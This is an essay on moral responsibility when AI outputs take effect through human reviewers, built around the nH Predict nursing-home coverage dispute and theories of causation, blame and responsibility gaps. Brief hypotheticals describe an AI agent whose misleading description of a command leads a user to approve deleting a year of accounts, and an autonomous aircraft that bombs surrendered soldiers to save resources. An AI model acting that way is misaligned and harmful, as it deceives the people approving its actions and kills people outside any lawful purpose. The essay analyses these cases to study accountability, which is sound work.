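# Moral responsibility for harm when AI systems act through human decisions

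## What makes a person responsible for a decision made with AI?

Many AI systems do harm only when a person acts on their output, such as an estimate of how long a patient needs care or a label marking a building as a military target. A *human decision point* is a step at which a person must accept, change or refuse an AI system's output before it takes effect. That person is the *reviewer*, whatever their job title. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how to divide responsibility for the harm among the reviewer, the organisation that deployed the system and the people who built it. They also disagree about whether having a reviewer makes a system less harmful. A dispute over nursing-home care in the United States raises most of these issues.

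### The nH Predict case

In June 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. She had a Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run version of American public health insurance for older people. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had contracted with a company called naviHealth to manage its members' nursing-home care. naviHealth had a tool, nH Predict, that uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people in a database of six million earlier patients, then estimates the patient's length of stay. It estimated 16.6 days for Walter.

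Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT obtained records of what happened next, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints their 2023 articles. Staff at naviHealth repeatedly referred to the tool's predictions when assessing whether Walter still qualified for coverage. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6 days in stating that she had recovered too much to meet Medicare's criteria. Security Health Plan stopped paying on the 17th day. Medical notes from that month rated her pain at the top of the scale, and she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. To continue treatment, Walter spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people with little money. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer should have paid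 for more than three further weeks of treatment for Walter, who died in December 2022.

UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the country, bought naviHealth in May 2020. Ross and Herman reviewed internal documents that gave staff a target for 2022: keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days nH Predict estimated. For 2023 the margin shrank to less than 1 per cent. Managers calculated it over a whole caseload, so ten patients with a combined estimate of 100 days could stay 101 days in total. Former employees said they could be disciplined or dismissed for missing the target. The company replied that the target was one measure among several and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care. Both targets date from years after Walter's denial, so they cannot explain it, but they are relevant to the pressure that later reviewers faced.

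The company says that physicians decide. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it, and that about 122 medical directors, all physicians, make every denial "without relying on nH Predict". That is hard to reconcile with Walter's case, in which a medical director cited 16.6 days, though citing a number does not prove reliance on it, and UnitedHealth did not yet own the company. More tellingly, the filing also states that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies. The estimate can therefore influence when somebody considers ending a stay, even if no physician ever looks at it.

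Two families sued UnitedHealth Group, its insurance arm and naviHealth in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old whose coverage ended after about 19 days of rehabilitation and whose family then paid for nearly a year of care, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but the contract claims survived. Those claims depend on whether "clinical services staff" and "physicians" decided claims, as the company had promised in writing.

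The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge in March, required the companies to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' judgement, and staff incentives. The judge left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions. In the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, the same judge let the companies amend their answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, includes no ruling on the merits or decision to certify a class. Walter's family would gain nothing from a verdict because the proposed class includes only members of UnitedHealth's own plans, from November 2019 on.

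### Who the parties are

The *developer* builds an AI system and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. In Walter's case, naviHealth supplied the tool, ran it and employed the people who read its output, while Security Health Plan hired naviHealth and stopped the payments, so there was one developer and arguably two deployers. After 2020 a single corporation owned both naviHealth and the largest insurer using it. The people behind the developer also changed over time. naviHealth began as SeniorMetrix, a small analytics firm that a former head of Medicare bought and renamed, and it changed hands three more times by 2020.

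Care coordinators and medical directors are reviewers at successive decision points. The coordinator approves a longer stay or refers the case to the medical director, who grants or denies the extension. Walter, the patient affected, had no say in the decision and could only appeal afterwards. A Wisconsin lawyer who represents such patients told Ross and Herman that she often found the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. naviHealth said that it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself, with patients and doctors.

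Both reviewers are *in the loop*, meaning they approve each output before it takes effect. A person *on the loop* watches a running system and can step in. If payments stopped automatically on the estimated day unless a nurse monitoring the list objected, that nurse would be on the loop. Someone watching an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal through many actions of its own) is also on the loop, unless the agent must wait for approval before each step, which puts the person in the loop. An output is held back if the person in the loop does nothing, but it takes effect if a person on the loop does nothing, which makes it harder to say afterwards that the person on the loop decided anything.

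### Control and knowledge

Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, excused people for much of what they do under compulsion or through ignorance, and later accounts of blame mostly keep two matching conditions. The *control condition* requires that a responsible person could have affected the outcome by their own choice. The *knowledge condition* requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might follow.

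On paper, a care coordinator has a good deal of control, but only to approve more days, which prevents the harm outright. UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators have the authority to do this. Former employees describe the job differently. Managers pushed back when coordinators tried to keep a patient past the estimated date, and raised the question of retraining if they kept trying. Physicians turned down most of the extensions they asked for. One coordinator had 27 patients at a time, and 40 in a bad week. Perhaps both accounts are true, and coordinators could approve more days but took a risk by doing so. A person who risks a job by saying yes still has a choice, and the usual view is that such pressure reduces blame without removing it.

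A medical director has the control that the coordinator lacks, since no denial goes out without a physician's decision. But suppose a director denies a claim without opening the file, and a colleague would have denied it anyway, so the patient would have lost coverage whatever the director did. Harry Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, used cases roughly like this to argue that people can be to blame even when they could not have done otherwise. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998), in *Responsibility and Control*, concluded from such cases that responsibility depends on whether the act came from the person's own capacity to recognise and respond to reasons. The director who left the file unopened meets that condition and looks blameworthy. It seems best, though, to separate blame for signing without reading from blame for the patient's loss of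 care, because only the second depends on having had some influence over that loss.

Coordinators know the most about a patient, but the medical director makes the final decision on a contested case. Coordinators talk to patients, in person or by telephone, and are often the first to learn that someone cannot climb the stairs at home. The medical director works from documents and may not read all of them. In 2021, when staff complained that a physician kept overturning their recommendations, a supervisor told them that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told Ross and Herman that the company had not heard of this complaint and that it trains its physicians to read everything.

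Neither reviewer was well placed to judge the tool. naviHealth had published no study of how well nH Predict performs and had not said in detail whose records the database holds. Even without that information, it is clear that an estimate reflecting the average stay of similar patients will be too short for those who are sicker than average. Other evidence was visible only to people higher up in the company. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the plaintiffs allege the company knew patients won about 90 per cent of appeals against these denials, while only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. The 90 per cent figure is the reversal rate among the few denials that were contested, which were probably less justified than the rest, so it is not the tool's error rate, although people often quote it that way. Still, if the allegation is right, the deployer had a warning that a single coordinator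 with 27 patients did not have.

"Should have known" covers a physician who did not know because they did not read the file, but philosophers disagree about how far it reaches. In *Culpable Ignorance*, Holly Smith (1983) analysed such cases as an earlier failure to find something out, followed by a later act done in the resulting ignorance. In *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, Gideon Rosen (2004) argued that if ignorance is blameworthy only when it results from an earlier wrong, and that wrong was itself done in ignorance, then blame must be traced further back, until we find somebody who knowingly did what they believed to be wrong. A physician who gradually began skimming files, under a quota, in an office where everybody skimmed, may never have done that. In *Who Knew?*, George Sher (2009) replied that people can be responsible for failing to notice what their evidence and their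 role should have made plain to them, even without an earlier knowing wrong. Sher's view seems more plausible for professionals, because reading the file is most of what a medical director is there to do, and failing to notice what it contains is therefore a poor defence.

### The senses of responsibility

"Who was responsible for what happened to Walter?" is several questions at once, because "responsible" has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with a sea captain who gets drunk and loses his ship. The captain was responsible for the ship's safety, he was responsible for losing it, and he may be legally responsible for the deaths. A storm could be responsible for the loss of a different ship, though no one would blame the storm. Five senses of the word matter for decisions made with AI.

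*Causal responsibility* means simply having contributed to the outcome. nH Predict has it, as the storm does, and so do both reviewers. It is difficult to measure how much the tool contributed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But the company adopted a new review service along with the software, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the estimates. A coordinator who asked for more days and was refused contributed very little to the denial beyond preparing the case. The denial could not go out without the medical director's decision.

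*Blameworthiness* requires control and knowledge as well as causation. A coordinator in 2023 who stopped asking for extensions because of the 1 per cent target did something wrong, if the patients needed the days, but did so under threat and with little chance of getting the extensions. The medical director in Walter's case had more authority and could have read the medical notes. The director may not have read them, may have read them but given the estimate too much weight, or may have made an honest clinical misjudgement. The second possibility would be an instance of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against other evidence. The judge's word "speculative" is a criticism of the grounds for the decision and leaves the director's state of mind open, so a firm verdict of blame would go beyond what is known. Judging the coordinator leniently does not make the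 director more blameworthy, because blame is not a fixed quantity to share out. Whoever set the 1 per cent target can be fully to blame for setting it while the coordinator and the director are each partly to blame for what they did under it.

*Answerability* means owing others an explanation, whether or not blame is due. The two reviewers, the coordinator and the medical director, differ most on this. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a coordinator until naviHealth dismissed her in 2023, said that relatives screamed at her and that she began telling them she was only a messenger because a physician made the final decision. She was close to what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The medical director owed the families reasons, even for a correct denial, but they met the coordinator instead.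 naviHealth says it offers to speak with caregivers before it issues a denial, but hospital staff told Ross and Herman that when they asked for explanations, the answer was that the method was proprietary.

*Duties for the future* fall on whoever can prevent the next harm, even if no one was at fault for past harm. Coordinators can record what they see and object when physicians ignore it, as several did in 2021 over patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. Medical directors can read the file and write down reasons that would justify their decision without the estimate. Neither group can abolish a staff target or test the tool's predictions against how patients fared, so those duties belong to the company.

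*Liability* is a legal duty to pay or be punished, which can exist without moral fault. The judge in Walter's case could settle who should pay for her treatment without deciding whether anyone had behaved badly. The Minnesota lawsuit names three companies and fifty placeholder defendants, but no individual reviewer. If the plaintiffs win, the companies will pay for breaking a promise about who makes the decisions. The medical directors who signed the denials may owe nothing in law, even though they were more answerable for those decisions than anyone else at the companies.

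### Can the AI system itself be to blame?

nH Predict is an easy case. It matches patients to records, and nobody supposes that it could have taken Walter's pain as a reason to let her stay. Most philosophers who have written on the question extend the verdict to present AI systems in general. Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer Systems*, argued that such systems have no intentions of their own and that their behaviour carries the intentions of the people who design and use them. On this view they belong in a moral assessment of what happened, as the captain's ship does, but not among the parties to blame. A second argument concerns what blame is for. To blame someone is partly to call for guilt, apology or amends, and it is unclear that any existing system has a point of view from which it could offer them.

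The first argument has weakened because a modern AI agent, unlike nH Predict, can state the moral reasons against an action and change course when a user objects. Opponents can therefore no longer argue simply that AI systems don't respond to reasons. The remaining dispute, about whether such behaviour involves understanding and concern, is not close to settled.

Some philosophers reject the majority view or part of it. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that a system can be a moral agent without having a mind if it interacts with its surroundings, changes its own states and adapts. They separated accountability from responsibility, arguing that people can correct, disconnect or delete such an agent without supposing that it deserves to suffer. Christian List started *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) with corporations,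 which many people already hold responsible as bodies distinct from their employees. He argued that if an organisation can qualify for responsibility by forming judgements, acting on them and having the relevant control, then a sufficiently capable AI system could in principle qualify too. This comparison gives the staff of naviHealth little excuse, because people who hold a corporation responsible for a denial do not usually excuse the physician who signed it.

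## Does a human's free choice relieve the people behind the system?

The physician's decision to sign a denial might excuse the corporation, even if the corporation's responsibility does not excuse the physician. When a family sues over a harmful output, the developer and the deployer can reply that a person reviewed the case and made the decision. UnitedHealth Group replies this way when it says that medical directors make every denial. If that person chose freely, the argument goes, they are responsible for the harm, and whoever built or bought the system only provided the opportunity for it.

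### The argument from the intervening agent

An *intervening agent* is a person whose free choice comes between someone's earlier act and the harm. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their cases, someone throws a lighted cigarette into bracken near a forest. The fire is about to go out when a second person deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré held that only the second person caused the forest fire. Their general rule is that a later act normally relieves the earlier person if it is "free, deliberate, and informed" and the later person means to exploit the situation without acting in concert with the earlier one.

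The House of Lords endorsed this rule in *Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), where a man handed a syringe of heroin to a drug user, who injected himself and died. The court held that the supplier had not caused the death, because the user had made a voluntary and informed decision. Antje du Bois-Pedain (2021) remarks in *Novus Actus and Beyond* that an addict craving the next dose is a strange model of free choice.

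Honoré appeals to personal identity to explain why a free choice should have this effect, in an argument summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. If everyone who made an outcome possible had an equal claim to it, a student's exam result would belong as much to the parents, teachers and doctor as to the student. We have achievements and failures of our own only because we limit what we attribute to other people. There is also some evidence that the rule matches ordinary thinking. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers uses experimental psychology to argue that Hart and Honoré's two main principles, which single out abnormal events and human choices as causes, are empirically well founded. But this evidence is about how people pick out causes, and critics of Hart and Honoré reply that the best explanation of an event need not settle who should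 answer for it.

The argument that a human's free choice relieves the people behind an AI system is strongest when the system's error contributes little to the harm. If a medical director sees that the tool's estimated stay is far too short for a patient but denies the claim anyway out of dislike for the family, the choice is free, deliberate and informed, and the people who built the tool have a good claim not to be blamed. But the tool's error did almost nothing in this case, because the director had already spotted it. The argument is weaker when a wrong output does harm because the reviewer believes it, since the reviewer then lacks the information needed to make an informed choice.

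### Mistake, pressure, foreseeability and inducement

Lawyers recognise several exceptions. A later choice may not relieve the earlier party if it was based on a mistake, made under pressure, foreseeable, or induced by the earlier party. These exceptions overlap, and courts have not applied them consistently.

Mistake is the most common exception at a human decision point. Suppose an AI agent asks a user to approve "cleaning up temporary files" and the command deletes a year of accounts. The user did not agree to that deletion, and the system wrote the description the user relied on. The case is harder when a reviewer could have caught the error but did not bother to look. Criminal courts have faced a similar question when a doctor negligently treats a wound that an attacker inflicted. They have generally refused to let the doctor's negligence relieve the attacker, while accepting that the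 doctor may be liable too. By analogy, a medical director who skims the file is at fault, but that does not excuse the company that supplied a bad estimate.

Someone who puts pressure on another person can similarly remain responsible for what that person does. If a gunman uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer fires back and kills the hostage, the gunman remains responsible for the death, even though the officer's shot may be voluntary and careless enough to support a negligence claim. Du Bois-Pedain uses the case to challenge Hart and Honoré's formula, because it is hard to call the shot unfree, unconsidered or uninformed. The case also suggests that less pressure is needed to keep the earlier party responsible than to excuse the later one. A care coordinator who stopped asking for extensions because of the 1 per cent target is still partly to blame, but the manager who set the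 target cannot cite the coordinator's choice as a defence, since the target was meant to influence it.

Foreseeability is more difficult. In *Blaue*, a woman with a stab wound refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds and died, and the court held her attacker responsible. Her refusal was a considered decision, so the formula would seem to relieve him. Yet if foreseeability were enough, the supplier in *Kennedy (No 2)* should have been guilty, because it is foreseeable that someone given a syringe of heroin will inject it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed treating this as a matter of degree. The more "expectable" a person's behaviour is, even if voluntary, the less it weakens the earlier party's connection to the result. Feinberg also considered how strong a stimulus the person needed. If a slight prompt was enough, their own character explains most of what they did, but if it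 took something extreme, the act is partly attributable to whoever supplied the stimulus.

Du Bois-Pedain applies this to *Wallace*, in which a woman poured acid over her sleeping former partner. He spent months in a coma, woke to constant pain and worsening disability, and hoped to improve until doctors ruled it out. He then obtained euthanasia in Belgium. Du Bois-Pedain argues that his decision did not break the chain of causation, because only the ruin of his life could have led him to it. The Court of Appeal let the murder charge go to the jury, which convicted the attacker only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. Feinberg's test may be better than the formula, but people can evidently disagree about how it applies even in an extreme case.

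It is very predictable that a reviewer will accept a recommendation that is usually right. The pressure to accept it varies more. A number on the third page of a file puts little pressure on the reviewer, while one that managers use to judge the reviewer's work puts on a lot. The developer usually controls how believable the number is, and the deployer decides what happens to a reviewer who ignores it.

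In *Field*, the leading recent case on inducement, the defendant persuaded the victim of his affection and knew that he would inherit under the victim's will. He secretly drugged the victim for months to make him believe he was losing his mind, then encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky. The alcohol and a sedative killed the victim. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction because the victim did not know that the defendant wanted him dead, which made his decision to drink uninformed. Du Bois-Pedain finds this strained, because the victim knew he was drinking whisky, and thinks the months of manipulation and the intention behind it are better reasons for the conviction. The difference would matter if a vendor secretly tuned a tool to produce more denials. The vendor could remain responsible under the court's reasoning just because a reviewer did not know of that purpose. Under du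 Bois-Pedain's approach, we would also ask what the vendor did to the reviewer's judgement.

### When the system's purpose is to shape the choice

An organisation that buys a recommendation system wants its reviewers to decide at least some cases differently than they would alone, since otherwise it would have no reason to pay for the system. The deployer therefore both foresees and intends that reviewers will follow the output. This puts it in a weaker position than the supplier in *Kennedy (No 2)*, who could at least say that he had put no pressure on the user.

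However, intending that reviewers follow an output is different from intending the harm. Courts say that intended consequences are never too remote, and du Bois-Pedain justifies this on the ground that somebody who aims at a forbidden result already has every reason they need to stop. This reasoning would apply to an insurer that used an estimate in order to cut off patients who still needed care, but not to a hospital that wants its radiologists to follow a diagnostic aid because it expects the aid to be right. UnitedHealth's targets show that managers wanted stays to match the estimates, but it is unproven whether anyone there aimed to deny necessary care.

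How a system shapes the choice also matters. A diagnostic aid that outlines a shadow on a scan gives the radiologist a reason she can check for herself. An insurer's claims system, by contrast, might fill in a denial in advance, hide the basis for it, and require a written justification only from reviewers who disagree. That system changes what reviewers do without giving them any better reason to do it. Both deployers influenced the decision, but the insurer also made it less free, so it would be odd for the insurer to defend itself by saying that the reviewer chose freely.

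A deployer may answer that the reviewer would have made the same decision without the system. This is often impossible to check, and it may not matter. People usually decide for several reasons at once. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, advice can contribute to a decision even if nobody can show that the person would have decided differently without it. A physician who read the notes, spoke to a nurse and saw the estimate may have relied on all three.

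The developer sometimes has a better defence than the deployer, because the deployer can itself be an intervening agent. A developer might test its tool, find that it underestimates the stays of very sick patients, say so prominently, and warn buyers against using the estimates as staff targets. If a buyer reads the warning and sets those targets anyway, its decision is free, deliberate and informed, and serves its own purposes. The developer has then done most of what we could ask of it, short of refusing the sale or cancelling the contract. naviHealth could not use this defence, because it both supplied nH Predict and managed the people who used it.

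### Does one person's share shrink another's?

So far the question has been whether the reviewer's choice breaks a chain, as if responsibility had to rest with either the reviewer or the people behind the system. Michael Zimmerman argued against a version of this assumption in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985). He held that, despite what the word "sharing" suggests, a harm does not come with a fixed amount of responsibility, so an additional guilty person need not leave less for the others. If two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet would have killed, neither is any less responsible because the other was there.

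The answer is less obvious when the harm needed both contributions, as when a wrong output has no effect until someone approves it. Zimmerman thought this made no difference either, because every cause depends on other conditions. Even a single bullet kills only if no wall stands in its way. One could object that a second person's shot is a cause in its own right, while the absence of a wall is only a background condition, so each person contributes only part of what produced the death.

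Even if the objection is right, the reviewer's guilt is not what reduces the developer's responsibility. Suppose that in one hospital a careless physician approves a wrong estimate, and in another a software fault lets the same estimate through without review. The developer contributed the same thing in both. If the developer is less responsible because the estimate was not enough on its own to cause the harm, that is equally true in the second hospital, where there is no careless physician to bear the rest of the responsibility. Compensation is different because the payments have to add up to the loss, so courts need a way to divide it.

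Christopher Kutz went further in *Complicity* (2000), arguing that people can be accountable for a harm to which they made no difference. His central example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned without any particular crew. If accountability required making a difference, each crew could excuse itself and nobody would be accountable for the firestorm. Kutz instead based accountability on *participatory intention*, the intention to do one's part in something a group does. A crew member who set out to do his part in the raid is therefore accountable for the harm the raid caused. Kutz holds the individual members accountable, so his account does not require the group to be a moral agent. Some individualists deny that a group can be one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*.

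At naviHealth, the engineers who maintained nH Predict, the managers who set targets and the physicians who signed denials all did their parts in managing nursing-home stays. On Kutz's view, none of them can escape responsibility by saying that somebody else made the decision or that a colleague would have done the same. This is hard on coordinators who fought for their patients, since they took part too. But Kutz lets the appropriate response vary with the person's role and with who is responding, so a family might reasonably expect an explanation from a coordinator and much more from an executive. His account fits a purpose-built tool much better than a general one, because a company that sells a general-purpose language model to thousands of businesses does not share a project with each of them in the way that naviHealth's engineers shared one with its physicians.

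Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a person who sets an AI agent's goals and limits in advance and then lets it act must answer for what it does, regardless of fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. An organisation that chooses a system and sets its reviewers' workload and instructions had the same kind of opportunity. If the reasoning extends to it, the organisation owes an explanation even when a reviewer's decision was free and informed and nobody above the reviewer is to blame.

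### Measuring responsibility by counting changes

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a numerical measure of responsibility in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). An act that was not a cause of the outcome has degree of responsibility 0. Any other act has degree 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6.

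Suppose a patient loses care only if the estimate is wrong, a coordinator accepts it and a medical director then denies the claim. If any one of these three things had not happened, the patient would have kept the care. No other change is needed, so k is 0, and the wrong estimate and both reviewers each have degree 1. These degrees add up to 3, which fits Zimmerman's view that responsibility has no fixed total.

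Suppose a panel of three reviewers decides by majority, and all three approve the harmful output. If one had refused, the other two would still have carried the decision. Each reviewer's approval would be decisive only if one colleague's vote changed, so k is 1 and each reviewer has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the vote had been 2–1 for approval, the two who approved would each have had a degree of 1 and the dissenter 0.

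| Arrangement | k for each approver | Degree of each approver | Degree of the wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers in turn, both must approve | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three reviewers, two must approve, vote 3–0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Three reviewers, two must approve, vote 2–1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Eleven reviewers, six must approve, vote 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1 |

The panel results are harder to accept as a measure of moral responsibility. The third reviewer's approval halves the other two's degree of responsibility, although they did nothing differently, and a deployer could lower every reviewer's degree by enlarging the panel. Zimmerman would presumably say that the measure again treats responsibility as a fixed quantity. The wrong output keeps its degree of 1 however large the panel is, assuming that the panel would not have approved the harm without it. So on this measure, extra reviewers reduce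 one another's responsibility but not the developer's.

The answer also depends on how one models the case. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's equally accurate rock would have. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if we may consider a situation in which Billy throws and somehow misses, and 1/2 if we rule that situation out as unreasonable. The same applies to the director discussed earlier, who denied a claim unread when a colleague would have denied it anyway. The director's degree is 1 if we may suppose that the colleague received the file and for some reason failed to deny it, and 1/2 if we may not.

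Degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate *degree of blame*, which is the average of a person's degree of responsibility over the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one. If the medical director who makes the final decision in the two-reviewer case thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the estimate is wrong, the director's degree of blame for approving it is 0.05 × 1, or 0.05. If reading the file would have raised that chance to 90 per cent, the degree of blame judged by what the director should have known is 0.9. A coordinator who also sees a 5 per cent chance of error, but expects the director to catch half of all errors, has a degree of blame of only 0.025. If the director likewise trusts the coordinator, both can end up with very little blame for a harm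 that either could have prevented.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, and acknowledge that moral judgement needs both. Their measure also leaves out duty, so a physician whose job is to read the file and a clerk whose job is to forward it each have degree 1 if the harm required both of them. The basic measure does not account for the size of a contribution either. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can hold 999 and another dumps 100, both have degree 1, because the porch collapses only under the two loads together. In a later review, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern considered a refined definition of cause that takes account of what is normal, which brings it closer to Hart and Honoré's. Chockler and Halpern suggested that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. That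 seems right, and the measure is probably best used to identify which approvals in a process mattered.

### Direct and facilitated harm in a developer's guidance

The idea that a free choice lessens an earlier party's responsibility also appears in what Anthropic calls a constitution, a published document describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. In the version online in June 2026, Anthropic says that people generally consider direct harms worse than "facilitated harms that occur via the free actions of a third party". It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, and considers the first more culpable, though both may have done wrong. Anthropic wants Claude to consider whether it is the "proximate cause" of a harm, along with other factors such as the harm's probability, severity and breadth.

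This is a more modest claim than Hart and Honoré's, because the person who facilitates a harm keeps some responsibility for it. Anthropic also takes foreseeability into account by asking Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the best policy for all of them. It says some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. A locksmith with a class of ten may reasonably expect no burglars among them. But if each of 1,000 users independently has a one in 1,000 chance of misusing an answer, the chance that at least one will is about 63 per cent. The developer can still predict the total number of misuses even if each user acts freely.

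The locksmith comparison fits malicious users well, because the burglar uses an accurate lesson for his own purpose. A reviewer who follows a bad recommendation usually has no harmful purpose and goes wrong by trusting the system's output. This is the exception for mistake, where the direct/facilitated distinction gives the developer little help. Other parts of the constitution cover some of these cases. Anthropic tells Claude never to deceive people or to influence them by means that "bypass their rational agency", which roughly matches the exception for inducement. But an honest error that a reviewer cannot detect breaks neither rule, and it may be the most common way a recommendation does harm.

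Anthropic also says that if a user gives false context to get help, at least part of the responsibility for the resulting harm "shifts" to that user. On Zimmerman's view, no responsibility shifts; the user is to blame for the lie, and anyone who reasonably relied on it is less to blame because they did not know the truth. The two views agree about who is to blame when the lie was convincing. They differ when anyone should have seen through it, because then the liar can be fully to blame and the developer can still be at fault for its safeguards.

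The distinction matters more because Anthropic requires human decision points in some of the most sensitive uses. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* reports that, under the version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect on 12 November 2026, a qualified human must be able to review Claude's recommendations when they affect a person's health or finances, and that person must know AI was involved. These requirements predate the update, according to Clubic. There are good reasons for them, but when a reviewer approves the recommendations, any resulting harm will pass through a human choice and look facilitated. If that alone made the harm count for less, a developer could reduce its apparent responsibility by requiring a signature, even from a reviewer who could not tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

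## Can such harm be no one's fault?

It seems unfair to blame a reviewer for approving a bad recommendation if they could not have known it was bad. The developer may also have a defence if it tested the system carefully and could not have predicted the error. A *responsibility gap* occurs when a harm seems to call for blame but no one meets the conditions for being blamed. Philosophers first described such gaps in cases where machines act without a human reviewer, and adding one seems like the obvious remedy.

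### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), began with the ordinary way of assigning responsibility for machines. A manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If someone burns their house down with an ordinary candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argued that learning machines do not fit this arrangement. In outline, the argument is:

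1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew the relevant facts.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it encounters in use, so its manufacturer cannot predict or control what it will do in a given case.
3. The operator cannot do so either, because no manual can list in advance what the machine will learn.
4. The machine itself is not a candidate for blame.
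5. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

One of his examples is a lift system in an office tower that adapts to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but it could not have foreseen that delay. The system learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable.

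Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to an imagined autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and Sparrow thought that blaming them for the choices of a system that learns would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an artillery officer does when shells may land off target, but Sparrow thought it less fair to blame the officer the more the weapon chose its own targets. He also ruled out holding the machine responsible, because he thought only something that can suffer can be punished.

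Sparrow added the moral premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. Matthias, by contrast, thought that society could not do without learning machines and would have to deal with the gap in its moral practice and laws.

Both arguments move too quickly from the claim that nobody could predict a particular harm to the claim that nobody is responsible for it. A drunk driver cannot predict whether they will hit anyone, or whom, but is still to blame if they do. Matthias dismisses statistical predictions in a footnote because they do not rule out errors. But a developer that knows its tool misreads 2.5 per cent of scans can expect about 25 errors in every 1,000, and may be at fault for selling it with that error rate. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, whose commanders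 do not fully control them. Yet it is natural to blame such a commander for the killings as well as for recruiting children. A narrower responsibility gap remains when everyone took a reasonable risk with reasonable care and the harm happened anyway.

### Can a reviewer close the gap?

In theory, a qualified reviewer closes even this narrow gap. Even if the machine is unpredictable, the reviewer sees each output before it takes effect, can refuse it, and knows enough to judge it. The reviewer therefore meets both the control and knowledge conditions.

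In a footnote about a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, Matthias considered having an expert verify every diagnosis. He called this the "trivial solution" and rejected it because the program was for places that had no expert. If every machine could have an expert beside it, he wrote, nobody would need the machine. That argument does not hold where hospitals and insurers give AI systems to experts, as they often do, to save time or to catch what the experts miss. Matthias's better objection was that a person cannot properly supervise a machine that has more information than they do or works too fast for them to follow.

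Sparrow agreed that human approval of lethal force would avoid his problem for a while, though he expected the speed of combat to push people out of the decision. He also saw that approval might not be enough. If a fighter pilot attacks an aircraft because software has wrongly marked it as hostile, the pilot has made the final decision, but it is unclear whether the pilot is to blame.

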